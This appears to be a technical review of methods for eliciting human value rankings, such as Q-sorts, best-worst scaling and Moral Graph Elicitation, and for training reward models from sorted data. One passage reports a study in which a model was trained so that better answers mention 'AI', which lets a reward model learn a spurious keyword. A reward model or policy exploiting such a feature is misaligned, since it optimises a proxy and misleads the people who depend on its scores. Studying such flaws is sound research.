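The program's checks would miss a model that lost track of its priorities and listed the remaining statements in the order they appeared in the prompt. Such a list would be valid, and the model might repeat it perfectly. Two of the 12 models produced practically identical sorts in ten runs at each of two settings, which could reflect firm priorities or a fixed habit. To find out which, a team can shuffle and renumber the statements before each run, then check whether a statement's rank depends on its position in the prompt.

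A model's reasons are also weaker evidence than a person's. Zheng and colleagues asked for them only after the program had filled the columns, and treated them as justifications rather than a record of how the model had decided.

They also tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered, using GPT-5.1. Single runs with the same wording had a correlation of about 0.48, so some variation was due to chance. Averaging three runs removes part of it. If wording made no difference, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to predict the reliability of averages, gives the correlation to expect between two such averages:

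expected correlation = (3 × 0.48) / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 0.73

The averages from differently worded prompts had rank correlations of only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Wording therefore seems to have changed the order much more than chance did. This was a small check on one model, but a team that relies on sorts from a language model should try several wordings before drawing conclusions about the model's priorities.

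### Do people give the same answers twice?

The most direct test of a person's sort is to have her repeat it a few days later. For the 140-statement grid, the correlation between the two sorts fixes the sum of squared differences in column number. Dividing that sum by 140 and taking the square root gives the typical distance between a statement's two positions:

| Correlation | Sum of squared differences | Typical distance, in columns |
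|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 128 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 2.14 |
| 0 | 1,280 | 3.02 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a typical statement can move by about one column. A high overall correlation is therefore not enough to interpret the exact position of a single statement.

The number of items determines how easily a correlation can arise by chance. Correlations between random sorts of m items average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). This is 0.08 for 140 statements, so a correlation of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. For nine responses it is 0.35, so even a correlation of 0.5 on a single prompt is weak evidence of agreement. Averaging over 50 prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.05.

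Repeated sorts also help to distinguish real disagreement between people from ordinary inconsistency. If two people each sort the same items twice, and each person's two sorts correlate at 0.8, inconsistency would limit the correlation between the two people to about 0.8, even if they had the same priorities. A correlation of 0.3 between them would then point to a real difference. But if each person's own sorts correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 between the two people is no evidence that they disagree.

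A full repeat is expensive, so a team can instead hide repeated items in a single sort. In a value sort, these are pairs of statements that say the same thing in different words, which careful sorters should place close together. In the 140-statement grid, two statements placed at random have a 36% chance of landing in the same column or neighbouring ones, so one close pair is weak evidence of careful sorting. The chance of five pairs all landing this close is only 0.6%. Repeated statements use up places in the grid, so it is best to choose ones that few people will want at the top.

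When annotators rank responses, a team can repeat some prompts later in the session with the answers in different positions on the screen. If an annotator prefers the answer on the left both times, the layout may be influencing her choices.

### A best-worst survey of 1,000 prompts

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) surveyed 20 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, to check preference labels from GPT-4.1. For each of 50 prompts, participants picked the best and worst of four responses, which amounts to a sort with quotas of 1, 2 and 1. The instructions told them to read everything before choosing, ignore the order of the responses, and consider six criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness.

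For seven of the 1,000 prompts, people picked the same response as both best and worst, and the researchers discarded those answers. Someone clicking at random would do this a quarter of the time, so there were probably about 28 random answers, or 3% of the total. This estimate misses people who clicked carelessly but avoided choosing the same response twice. Still, if the interface had blocked such answers, the researchers would have lost a useful sign of careless clicking.

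GPT-4.1 had ranked the same responses in full, which allowed three comparisons:

| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same best response | 54.16% | 25% |
| Same worst response | 42.49% | 25% |
| Person's best ranked above person's worst | 75.35% | 50% |

Hahm and colleagues call this substantial agreement. It is well above chance, but the best and worst responses should be the easiest pair to order, and GPT-4.1 reversed about one in four such pairs. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with GPT-4.1 more closely. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders), so the two models agreed on 74% of all pairs, including the close ones.

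Only one person judged each prompt, so the survey can't show how often two people would have agreed. If two people also disagreed about a quarter of such pairs, GPT-4.1 would be about as good a judge as another person. Having a second participant judge 100 of the prompts would have given a rough estimate.

The survey also showed that careful annotators can produce misleading data. Hahm and colleagues had trained the model that wrote the responses to give either good answers that kept mentioning "AI" or poor answers that didn't. For 36.05% of the prompts, people chose a response that mentioned "AI" as best and one that didn't as worst. They did the reverse for only 1.31%.

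The better answers tended to contain the keyword, though people probably weren't choosing them because of it. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But a best-worst choice records only which response won, so a reward model could still learn that mentioning "AI" is good.

Repeating the survey or adding more annotators wouldn't reveal this problem, because everyone could consistently prefer the better answers. Asking annotators for written reasons might reveal it, since they would be more likely to mention accuracy than the keyword. A team can also test a suspicious feature by making pairs of responses that differ in that feature and little else.

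### When the grid doesn't fit

Annotators may object to the quotas. The best evidence comes from staff appraisal, where some firms limit how many employees a manager can place in each category. In two experiments reported in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008) found that people considered a forced distribution harder and less fair than an ordinary rating scale, especially when employees performed at similar levels or when the ratings served administrative purposes. These reactions affected how confident raters felt about giving feedback and using the system again. In *Who is attracted to an organisation using a forced distribution performance management*, Blume, Rubin and Baldwin (2013) pass on advice from the same research group to expect some resistance from managers.

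Annotators may care less about fairness than people rating employees do, since nobody loses a bonus when a chatbot response comes last. The difficulty of ranking is more likely to carry over, because similar responses are hard to tell apart, just as similar employees are. A comment box after each sort is enough to help identify the cause of complaints. If they come mainly from sets of similar responses, the cause is probably the quotas, but if they come from every set, it may be the instructions or the interface.

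The sorts can also show that the columns fit participants' views poorly. Zheng and colleagues combined the sorts of 22 people with similar priorities into one composite, named "Empathic Protection". Its lowest column contained the statements that a society with high levels of homelessness and hunger is failing morally, and that unequal pay for the same work is unjust. According to the instructions, this column was for "principles you find most harmful, morally troubling, or dangerous". It seems unlikely that people who prioritise empathy and protection saw the two statements this way.

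One explanation is that these people agreed with nearly everything and had to put something at the bottom. But at least five of the eight statements in that column mention something bad, such as unjust systems or traditions that cause serious harm. Some people may have rated the bad thing instead of the statement about it, and placed a statement about homelessness under "Extremely unacceptable" because they find homelessness unacceptable. The written reasons could show which explanation is right. If people misread the statements, the team should rewrite them, because changing the quotas won't help.

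The table lists warning signs that a team can look for in a pilot:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Most items get the same rating | Little effort, or items that really are equally good | Have people pick the best and worst first, then see whether they make the same picks on another day |
| The same response is both best and worst | Clicking without reading | Check that person's response times and repeated items |
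| The last items take much less time than the first | Tiredness, or too many items | Try a smaller set and compare how well people repeat their sorts |
| The ends stay the same on a repeat but the middle changes | No firm views about the middle items | Ask people to compare some of the middle items with a tie option |
| People repeat their own sorts well but disagree with one another | Different priorities, or different readings of the question | Compare their written reasons |
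| Rank depends on position on the screen or in the prompt | Order effects, or a model copying the list it received | Shuffle the items and repeat |
| Statements that people agree with fall in the "unacceptable" column | Too many places at the bottom, misleading labels, or misread statements | Compare the grid with the first three piles and read the reasons |
| Complaints come mostly from certain sets | Responses too similar for the quotas | Let some people sort those sets without quotas |
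| Responses with one particular feature nearly always win | People like the feature, or better answers happen to contain it | Compare responses that differ only in that feature |

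## Separating central from peripheral values

A completed value sort shows which statements a person put ahead of others. It is tempting to call the ones in the top column her central values, but "central" can mean three different things:

| A central value is one that | How to find it | What a sort reveals |
|---|---|---|
| outranks most of the person's other values | Have her put the values in order | The order, within the limits of the quotas |
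| she won't give up for gains elsewhere | Offer larger and larger gains until she gives way | Nothing |
| shapes many of her other judgements | Check whether it predicts her opinions and behaviour | Nothing on its own |

A forced sort can rank a value that someone would compromise above one that she wouldn't. She might put honesty at the top and still want a chatbot to tell a small lie to comfort a dying patient. She might put privacy in the middle because it seldom comes up, yet refuse to hand over a friend's medical records whatever the benefit.

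A highly ranked value may also have little influence on other judgements. In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) surveyed American adults about freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. In a series of choices, 43% favoured freedom over all four other values. For morality, the figure was 23%, and 26% favoured it over none of the others. Yet morality was the strongest predictor of whether people called themselves liberal or conservative and which party they supported.

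This kind of evidence can show a value's influence only when people rank that value differently. If everybody had put freedom first, its rank couldn't have predicted anything, even if freedom shaped every political opinion they held.

### Unimportant or wrong?

A peripheral value has little weight in a person's priorities, which is different from a value she rejects. Where each one lands depends on the label of the lowest column:

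| Label of the lowest column | Value with little weight | Value the person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| "Unacceptable" | Middle | Bottom |
| "Least important" | Bottom | Bottom |

Zheng and colleagues used labels of the first kind. Their column labels run from "Extremely important" through "Slightly important" and "Neutral / mixed" to "Slightly unimportant", and the labels below that describe what is wrong or unacceptable. Participants who followed these labels would place peripheral values between +1 and −1, in three columns that hold 68 of the 140 statements, rather than at −4. However, the quotas made the labels difficult to follow.

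With a label like "least important", peripheral and rejected values share the bottom column and the sort can't separate them.

The Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire of 57 values, avoids the problem by giving rejection its own code. Lee, Soutar and Louviere describe the procedure in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. People first choose and rate their most important value. They then choose the value most opposed to their own and score it −1. If they oppose none, they choose the least important value and score it 0 or 1. Finally, they rate the rest from −1 to 7, where 0 means "not important". A forced sort can do the same by asking people to mark the statements they reject, regardless of where the quotas placed those statements.

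### Who decides how many values are central?

Zheng and colleagues told participants to reserve the top column (+4) for "a very small set of core principles", but the grid required exactly eight statements there. A person with twelve core principles must move four of them down to +3, and a person with three must add five other statements to +4. Both finished sorts have eight statements at +4, so they don't show how many principles each person considers core.

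No single cut-off works for both people. If an analyst counts only the eight items in the top column as central, he misses four of the first person's twelve core principles and wrongly includes five items for the second person, who has only three core principles. Including the +3 column brings the total to 20 items. That makes room for all twelve of the first person's core principles, but it also adds eight items she considers less important, and 17 of the 20 would be wrong for the second person.

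It would be better to let each person decide how many of her values are central. Once the grid is final, she can order the 20 statements in the top two columns, rather than all 140, and draw a line below the last one she considers central. She should also be able to say that none of them is central.

### Rokeach's case for ranking

Survey researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether people should be asked to rank their values. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank two lists of 18 values each. He thought the order revealed a person's values. Most people approve of freedom, honesty and security, so their approval does little to predict what they will do when two of these conflict. Their ranking is a better predictor, because people can be expected to follow whichever value they consider more important.

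Critics replied that ranking takes longer, demands more concentration and can produce differences that people don't feel. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two formats with data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. A fuller account of the experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, shows that the "ranking" was a forced distribution. From a list of 13 qualities in a child, people chose the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. These quotas of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 put 55 of the 78 possible pairs in order.

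The survey assigned people to formats at random. Among parents, 655 completed the forced distribution and 318 rated each quality on a five-point scale. The two groups ranked the qualities in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. In both formats, honesty came first and the last quality was acting as a boy, girl or child should. But the ratings were much more bunched. With both formats scored from 0 to 4, average scores ranged from 2.71 to 3.64 for the ratings and from 0.84 to 3.12 for the forced distribution.

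The relationship between the values depended on the format. In the sorts, factor analysis found one dimension, with self-direction (good judgement, responsibility, curiosity) at one end and conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) at the other. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity were separate dimensions with a correlation of +0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

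Each pattern comes partly from its format. With ratings, some parents score everything high, which raises the correlations between qualities. In a forced distribution, the total is fixed, so a factor's loadings must add up to zero, and some qualities must load in the opposite direction from others whatever parents think.

The researchers split the rating data into a general tendency to rate everything high and a preference for self-direction over conformity, so that they could compare the formats fairly. They then tried to predict that preference from parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion. These factors explained 44% of its variation in the sorts and 27% in the ratings. This is decent evidence for the forced distribution, but the predictors came from earlier studies that had also used rankings, which may have favoured ranking here. The one-dimensional model also fitted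 the sorts only marginally, scoring 0.66 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) tested whether careless raters had caused the disagreement. When they removed people who had avoided hard choices by rating all the qualities about equally high, the remaining ratings gave results much like those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method.

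The result shows which respondents caused the discrepancy, but it doesn't show that they had a ranking in mind and didn't bother to report it. A parent who sincerely thinks all 13 qualities are extremely important gives the same answers as one who isn't paying attention.

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported instead that ratings were more valid. Earlier studies of Rokeach's values, reviewed in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, had already produced mixed results, with rankings slightly more stable over time but ratings somewhat better at predicting other measures. It seems safest to choose a method based on what the team wants to learn. A forced distribution is suited to finding out what people put first when values conflict, but finding out which values they hold at all requires ratings.

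### Do people have an order to report?

Jacoby tested Rokeach's assumption. In the survey, people saw every possible set of three from the five political values, ten sets in all, and chose the most and least important value in each. Each pair of values appeared in three sets, so Jacoby could check whether people repeated their choices and whether those choices formed a consistent order or a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

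Of the 812 people who finished, 83.5% made the same choice all three times for at least five of the ten pairs, compared with about 8% expected if they had tossed coins. 70% made choices that formed a complete order, compared with about 12% expected from coin tosses. Most people therefore seem to have something like an order, at least for five familiar values with definitions on the screen.

A few weeks later, after the 2006 election, 652 people ranked the same five values directly. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70. With five values, a correlation of that size can mean that the first value falls to third place while the second and third each move up one. So even a typical person may not put their most central value first in a single ranking.

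For 12% of people, the correlation with their earlier choices was negative. Nearly half of random rankings would also correlate negatively, so 12% is about what we would expect if a quarter of the sample answered at random and everyone else had a stable order. Some people may have changed their minds, though Jacoby considers measurement error more likely. A team needs to have a person repeat the sort before using it to say what is central to her, but averages over many people are safer to use.

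### Best-worst choices between Schwartz's values

Best-worst scaling breaks the task into small sets, and Lee and colleagues used it to build a shorter version of the Schwartz Value Survey. They randomly assigned members of an Australian online panel either to rate the values as usual (202 people) or to pick the most and least important values in each of 11 sets (404 people). They scored each value by subtracting its "least important" picks from its "most important" picks, much as Kiritchenko and Mohammad had scored words.

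The ratings and the best-worst scores both put care for close others (benevolence) first and power last. Four of the ten average ratings were identical at 4.36, while the best-worst scores separated nearly all the values. The best-worst data also came closer to the circular order of values that Schwartz's theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.73 for the ratings. However, Lee and colleagues used only the three most reliable items for each value in the best-worst version, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. The best-worst format also cannot show whether a person opposes a value, because she picks "least important" both for values she rejects and for those she merely cares less about.

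The links with behaviour are more informative, since they bear on whether a highly ranked value influences anything else. Participants reported how often they did 20 things, two for each value. The table counts significant correlations between a value and a behaviour that belonged to a different value, so lower numbers are better:

| Scores | Mismatched correlations | Excluding neighbouring values |
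|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 86 | 55 |
| Ratings adjusted for each person's averages | 20 | 7 |
| Best-worst choices | 28 | 8 |

Best-worst choices clearly beat raw ratings but did no better than adjusted ratings. A team that already has ratings can therefore recover much of the relative information by adjusting them, without running a new study, unless people gave every value the same score. The best-worst questionnaire took 12 minutes less on average, contrary to the usual complaint that comparing values is slower than rating them.

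### Finding people with similar priorities

The evidence so far concerns single values. Q methodology groups people whose whole sorts are similar, which shows which values are central to a shared viewpoint.

An analyst first correlates every person's sort with every other person's. Suppose Ana and Ben's sorts correlate at 0.8, as do Carla and Dev's, but every correlation across the two pairs is 0.1. Factor analysis then finds two factors. Each person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their sort and that factor. Ana and Ben have loadings of about 0.95 on the first factor and 0.05 on the second, while Carla and Dev have the reverse.

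With real data, the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, often by checking which are larger than random data would produce. The analyst then rotates the factors so that, as far as possible, each person has a high loading on only one.

A common rule counts a loading as significant if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. Correlations between random sorts of 140 statements have a standard deviation of about 1/√140, so the threshold is:

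2.58 / √140 = 0.218

This threshold is low. At a loading of 0.218, the factor accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a person's sort (0.218² = 0.048). With 40 statements, the threshold would be 0.41. Because longer lists of statements lower the threshold, a sort can more easily pass it on several factors at once. Analysts call such sorts confounded.

Finally, the analyst averages the sorts that define each factor, usually giving more weight to higher loadings, and places the statements in the original grid in order of their averages. The result is a factor array, the sort an ideal member of the group would produce. The array has the same quotas as the individual sorts, so a statement can reach the top column even if no member placed it there, for instance if every member placed it at +3.

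### Three viewpoints among 35 people

Zheng and colleagues found three factors in their human sorts and named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. They list 22, 8 and 5 defining sorts respectively, which accounts for all 35 participants. They also mark some sorts as confounded, so they apparently assigned each participant to the factor with the highest loading, including people who partly shared another viewpoint.

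The table gives the positions of six statements, in shortened form:

| Statement | Empathic Protection | Civic Decency | Liberty & Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to a group doesn't excuse seriously wronging outsiders | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| People should be free to choose their own way of life | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| We should protect people from physical harm, even at personal sacrifice | −2 | −4 | +3 |
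| Failing to comfort a close friend in deep distress is a serious failure | −3 | −3 | +4 |
| Governments shouldn't tightly control what information citizens can access | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Protecting children comes first, even if it restricts some adult freedoms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three viewpoints, the first statement has high priority and the last is in the middle. The groups differ on the others.

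The names are hard to reconcile with these positions. Liberty & Accountability has the statement against government control of information in its lowest column, next to one about holding people accountable when they benefit from unjust systems. Most of its top column is about care, such as helping the vulnerable and comforting friends. In Empathic Protection, protecting people from harm has a low priority.

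People may have rated government control itself instead of the statement against it, the same mistake they made with the statements about homelessness and unequal pay. Liberty could then be central to someone whose sort showed the opposite. The statements were in English, which only six participants listed as a native language. A few such mistakes could change a factor based on five people.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis 35 times, leaving out a different person each time. On average, the new factors correlated with the originals at 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950, though the third factor's correlation once fell to 0.751. No single participant is responsible for the overall pattern, but this test can't detect a mistake that several people shared.

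The group sizes don't measure how common each viewpoint is. The participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old.

### Comparing language models with people

Zheng and colleagues then tested how closely 12 language models matched this human structure. Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), giving 240 sorts.

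To compare the human and model results, the researchers treated each statement as a point in space. Its human coordinates were its columns in the three factor arrays, so the statement about choosing one's own way of life is at (1, 4, −1). For each model, they used principal components analysis to find the three main patterns in how its ten sorts differed, and used a statement's weights in those patterns as its coordinates. They then rotated one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates, with 1 indicating a perfect match.

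The best score was 0.372. The table shows seven of the models at temperature 0:

| Model | Average correlation between its own runs | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | No score |

Less consistent models tend to be more similar to humans. Across the 19 scored combinations of model and temperature, the correlation between consistency and similarity is −0.82. This pattern is strong, although most models appear twice, so there are fewer than 19 independent cases.

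The method itself could produce this pattern. The human structure comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from differences between its repeated runs. A model that gives the same sort every time has no such differences, so it can't be scored. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading a missing score as either high or low similarity. They are right in principle to treat consistency and similarity as separate properties, but their measure doesn't separate them.

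It also leaves out a model's firmest priorities. If a model puts a statement in the top column in all ten runs, or always at the bottom, the statement doesn't vary and its coordinates are zero. The rotation can also reverse a pattern. Because the rotation is chosen to give the best fit, random coordinates would typically score around 0.1, and the scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro are no higher than that.

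As a simpler measure, Zheng and colleagues also averaged each model's sorts, correlated the average with each of the three human arrays, and kept the highest correlation. This measure works even for a perfectly consistent model. The median was 0.143 and the maximum 0.332, so the models' priorities still looked only weakly similar to human ones. Models that scored higher on this measure tended to score lower on the main one (a correlation of −0.41), and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main measure captures more than average priorities. The average sort is more direct evidence of which values a model ranks highest.

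A correlation of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing how well a new person would match the arrays, which the researchers could estimate by holding out one participant at a time. The average should also cover several versions of the prompt, since GPT-5.1, the top scorer on the main measure, ordered the statements very differently when the prompt's wording changed. To compare structures properly, a team could take one average sort from each of many models and look for factors among the models, as it does among people.

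### Asking which value is wiser

In a sort, people rank values against each other in one order for all situations. In Moral Graph Elicitation, they judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested this method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

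Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own. Each interview produced a card listing what a person with the participant's value looks for. The cards are much more specific than typical sorting statements. "Honesty", for example, could become separate cards about admitting the limits of one's evidence, preventing misunderstandings, and saying what feels true to oneself.

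The participants then compared cards to judge which values were wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, either because the first clarifies what really mattered about the second or because it balances that with something else. For instance, participants agreed that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

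A value that loses such a comparison isn't necessarily peripheral, because the wiser value may include what was good about it, whereas a statement placed low in a sort has only been outranked by others. Two values can also swap positions between contexts, which a single sort can't show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) contrasts this approach with voting, which treats values as competing preferences.

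The study produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links, where each link means that a majority judged one value wiser than another in some context. The researchers then identified the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. PageRank passes support along the links, so if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's score. A value contributed by a woman who had considered an abortion ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower when the researchers counted direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can identify expertise, though one example is weak evidence.

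The process took participants a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value hadn't won. But the graph's 100 links cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. It doesn't rank the values in unlinked pairs, whereas a forced sort orders most pairs.

The larger problem is that participants compared the cards through stories written by GPT-4. Each story described someone who moved from one value to the other, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. A simple check would be to give half the participants a story in which the change runs in the opposite direction. If they approved of the reverse change just as often,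 the link would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

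## Training a reward model on sorted data

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on full Q-sorts. In the closest work, the 140-statement study, Zheng and colleagues used sorts only to compare language models with people. A team that wants to train on sorted data has to borrow from research on rankings, and the steps below extend that research to Q-sorts, where it hasn't been tested.

The team can train a reward model almost directly on sorted responses. If annotators sorted value statements instead, the team must first decide how much each value should count toward a response's score.

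### Three ways to turn a sort into a loss

Suppose an annotator sorts four responses with quotas of 1, 2 and 1, putting A at the top, B and C in the middle and D at the bottom. Partway through training, the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

The simplest method splits the sort into its five ordered pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. The team leaves out the pair B and C because they share a column. Four of the five pairs have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each. The fifth, A and D, has a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127, which brings the total loss to 1.38.

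The second method uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. Each response's chance of winning a round is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses still available. For A, B, C and D, these quantities are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1:

- A wins the first round with probability 7.39 / 13.83 = 0.534.
- B wins the second with probability 2.72 / 6.44 = 0.422.
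- C beats D with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731.

Multiplying these gives 0.165 for the order A, B, C, D. The sort is also compatible with A, C, B, D, which has the same probability because B and C have the same score. The probability of the sort is the sum of the two, 0.33, and the loss is −log 0.33 = 1.11. If all four scores were equal, each of the 12 possible sorts would have probability 0.083.

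The third method is regression, which trains the model to predict the column numbers +1, 0, 0 and −1 directly. Every score in the example is 1 too high, so the squared errors add up to 4. If the team first subtracts the prompt's average score from each score, every error becomes zero.

The three losses use different units, so only the change along each row of this table is meaningful. It shows what happens when the model doubles its score gaps:

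| Method | Loss at scores 2, 1, 1, 0 | Loss at scores 4, 2, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Regression, after subtracting the average | 0 | 2 |

As the model becomes more confident in the annotator's order, the first two losses fall, but the regression loss rises because it uses the column number as a measurement.

### Why column numbers make poor targets

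Regression on column numbers assumes that neighbouring columns are equally far apart in quality. An annotator who would rate responses A, B, C and D as 7, 6, 2 and 1 sees the largest difference between B and C, but her sort puts those two in the same column, so they get the same target.

A forced distribution also assumes the same spread of quality for every prompt. With these quotas, the targets always average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.71. One prompt might have a correct medical answer at the top and a dangerous one at the bottom, while another has four answers that differ only in punctuation. If the reward model learns its targets perfectly, moving from the worst response to the best raises the reward by 2 points in either case. The penalty for drifting from the original model is in the same units, so training gives fixing the punctuation as much weight as fixing the medical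 advice.

The two ranking losses also use only the order within each prompt, so they can't show which prompt matters more. But they don't fix the size of any gap, so the reward model can learn a wide gap where annotators order similar responses consistently and a narrow one where they don't.

These objections don't apply to regression on real ratings, which worked about as well as pairwise training on the HelpSteer2 data. Annotators chose those ratings to describe each response, whereas the quotas in a forced sort fix how many responses get each number.

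### Columns with many items

Summing over orders is easy for small sets. Sorting nine responses with quotas of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 leaves only 24 possible rankings. But the 28 statements in the middle column of the 140-statement grid have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible orders. This matters if a team wants to estimate how a group of people ranks the statements.

Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, make the calculation manageable. They first split the probability of a sort into separate factors, each the chance that one column beats everything below it. For the nine responses, this reduces 24 orders to 11. A column of 20 would still have more than 10¹⁸, so they also replace the sum for each column with an integral. This relies on a known property of the Plackett-Luce model: adding random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) to each score and sorting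 the results gives exactly the model's probabilities. A column beats the rest whenever its lowest noisy score is above the highest noisy score below it:

P(column beats the rest) = ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − u^(e^(w − R))) du

The product has one factor for each item in the column, where w is the item's score and R is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over every item ranked below the column. In the example, the integral is 0.534 for A against the other three and 0.617 for B and C against D, and multiplying the two again gives 0.33. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the column size, so the calculation stays practical for large columns.

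In simulations by Ma and colleagues, this method recovered the true scores better than simpler approximations. They also used it to choose tags for documents, but they did not apply it to sorts by human annotators.

### Does the Plackett-Luce loss train better models?

The best comparison of the two ranking losses comes from a related problem. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs and follow instructions that automatic checks could verify. One response counted as better than another only if it passed every check the other passed and at least one more. If each passed a check that the other failed, neither ranked above the other. A forced sort is a simpler case of such a partial order, so the same summed likelihood applies.

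One version of the training used this likelihood, and another applied a pairwise loss to the same kind of partial orders. The table shows the percentage of test problems on which the trained model met every requirement:

| Task and model | Summed Plackett-Luce | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| Short Python problems, Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Competition-style programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 25.9 | 21.7 |
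| Instructions with one to five constraints, Qwen3-4B | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Instructions at four levels of difficulty, Qwen3-4B | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The Plackett-Luce version led in every row, and in the programming tests, computing its loss added less than 0.1% to training time. But its lead on instructions with one to five constraints is negligible, and the competition-style result comes from a single training run.

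Yamashita and colleagues also trained the language models directly, without a separate reward model, and they used automatic checks. Unlike those checks, human annotators get tired and misplace items, and nobody knows which loss is less affected by such mistakes. A team can compare the two losses without collecting more data, because both use the same sorts.

### Five pairs are not five judgements

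An annotator who puts A above B and B above D has already put A above D, so the third pair adds no new decision. In the example, multiplying the probabilities of the five pairs gives 0.25, while the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole sort is 0.33. The product is lower because the pairs tend to be right or wrong together. One careless sort also produces several bad pairs.

Pairs from one sort also repeat the same text. A response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings, InstructGPT's reward model could update on one response eight separate times, and it overfitted. Keeping each prompt's pairs together let the model score each response only once, which improved accuracy on held-out comparisons and took less computing. For nine responses with 31 ordered pairs, the model scores nine texts instead of 62.

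They also divided each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise, a prompt with nine ranked responses and 36 pairs would count six times as much as one with four responses and six pairs. With a forced sort, the team should divide by the number of ordered pairs, so the loss in the example becomes 1.38 / 5 = 0.28.

Grouping the pairs prevents the repeated updates, but the pairs remain just as dependent on one another. A team that calculates a margin of error should therefore count prompts or annotators, not pairs. It should also keep all the responses to a prompt together in either the training data or the test data. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both.

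Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove that when rankings are split into pairs, the estimates still approach the true scores as the number of compared items grows, provided that enough comparisons link the items. But they give every item its own score and assume that items appear in many different comparisons. Responses usually appear in only one sort, so a reward model has to generalise from their text, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also concerns full rankings and choices of a single best item, so it doesn't address the problem of responses that share a column.

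### Handling two responses in the same column

A team can leave out pairs that share a column, or it can record them as ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each response half a win:

loss = −½ log P(B beats C) − ½ log P(C beats B)

This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so it pulls the two scores together. Pulling them together is right if the annotator thinks B and C are about equally good, but quotas can also group a response that deserves a 6 with one that deserves a 2.

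To see how much the choice matters, suppose the true scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and that many annotators rank the responses as the Plackett-Luce model predicts before filling the quotas of 1, 2 and 1. The table compares the true chance that the better response wins with the share of wins the reward model would see in its training data:

| Pair | True chance | Shared columns left out | Shared columns as half a win each |
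|---|---|---|---|
| A beats D | 88.1% | 89.7% | 85.9% |
| A beats B | 73.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% |
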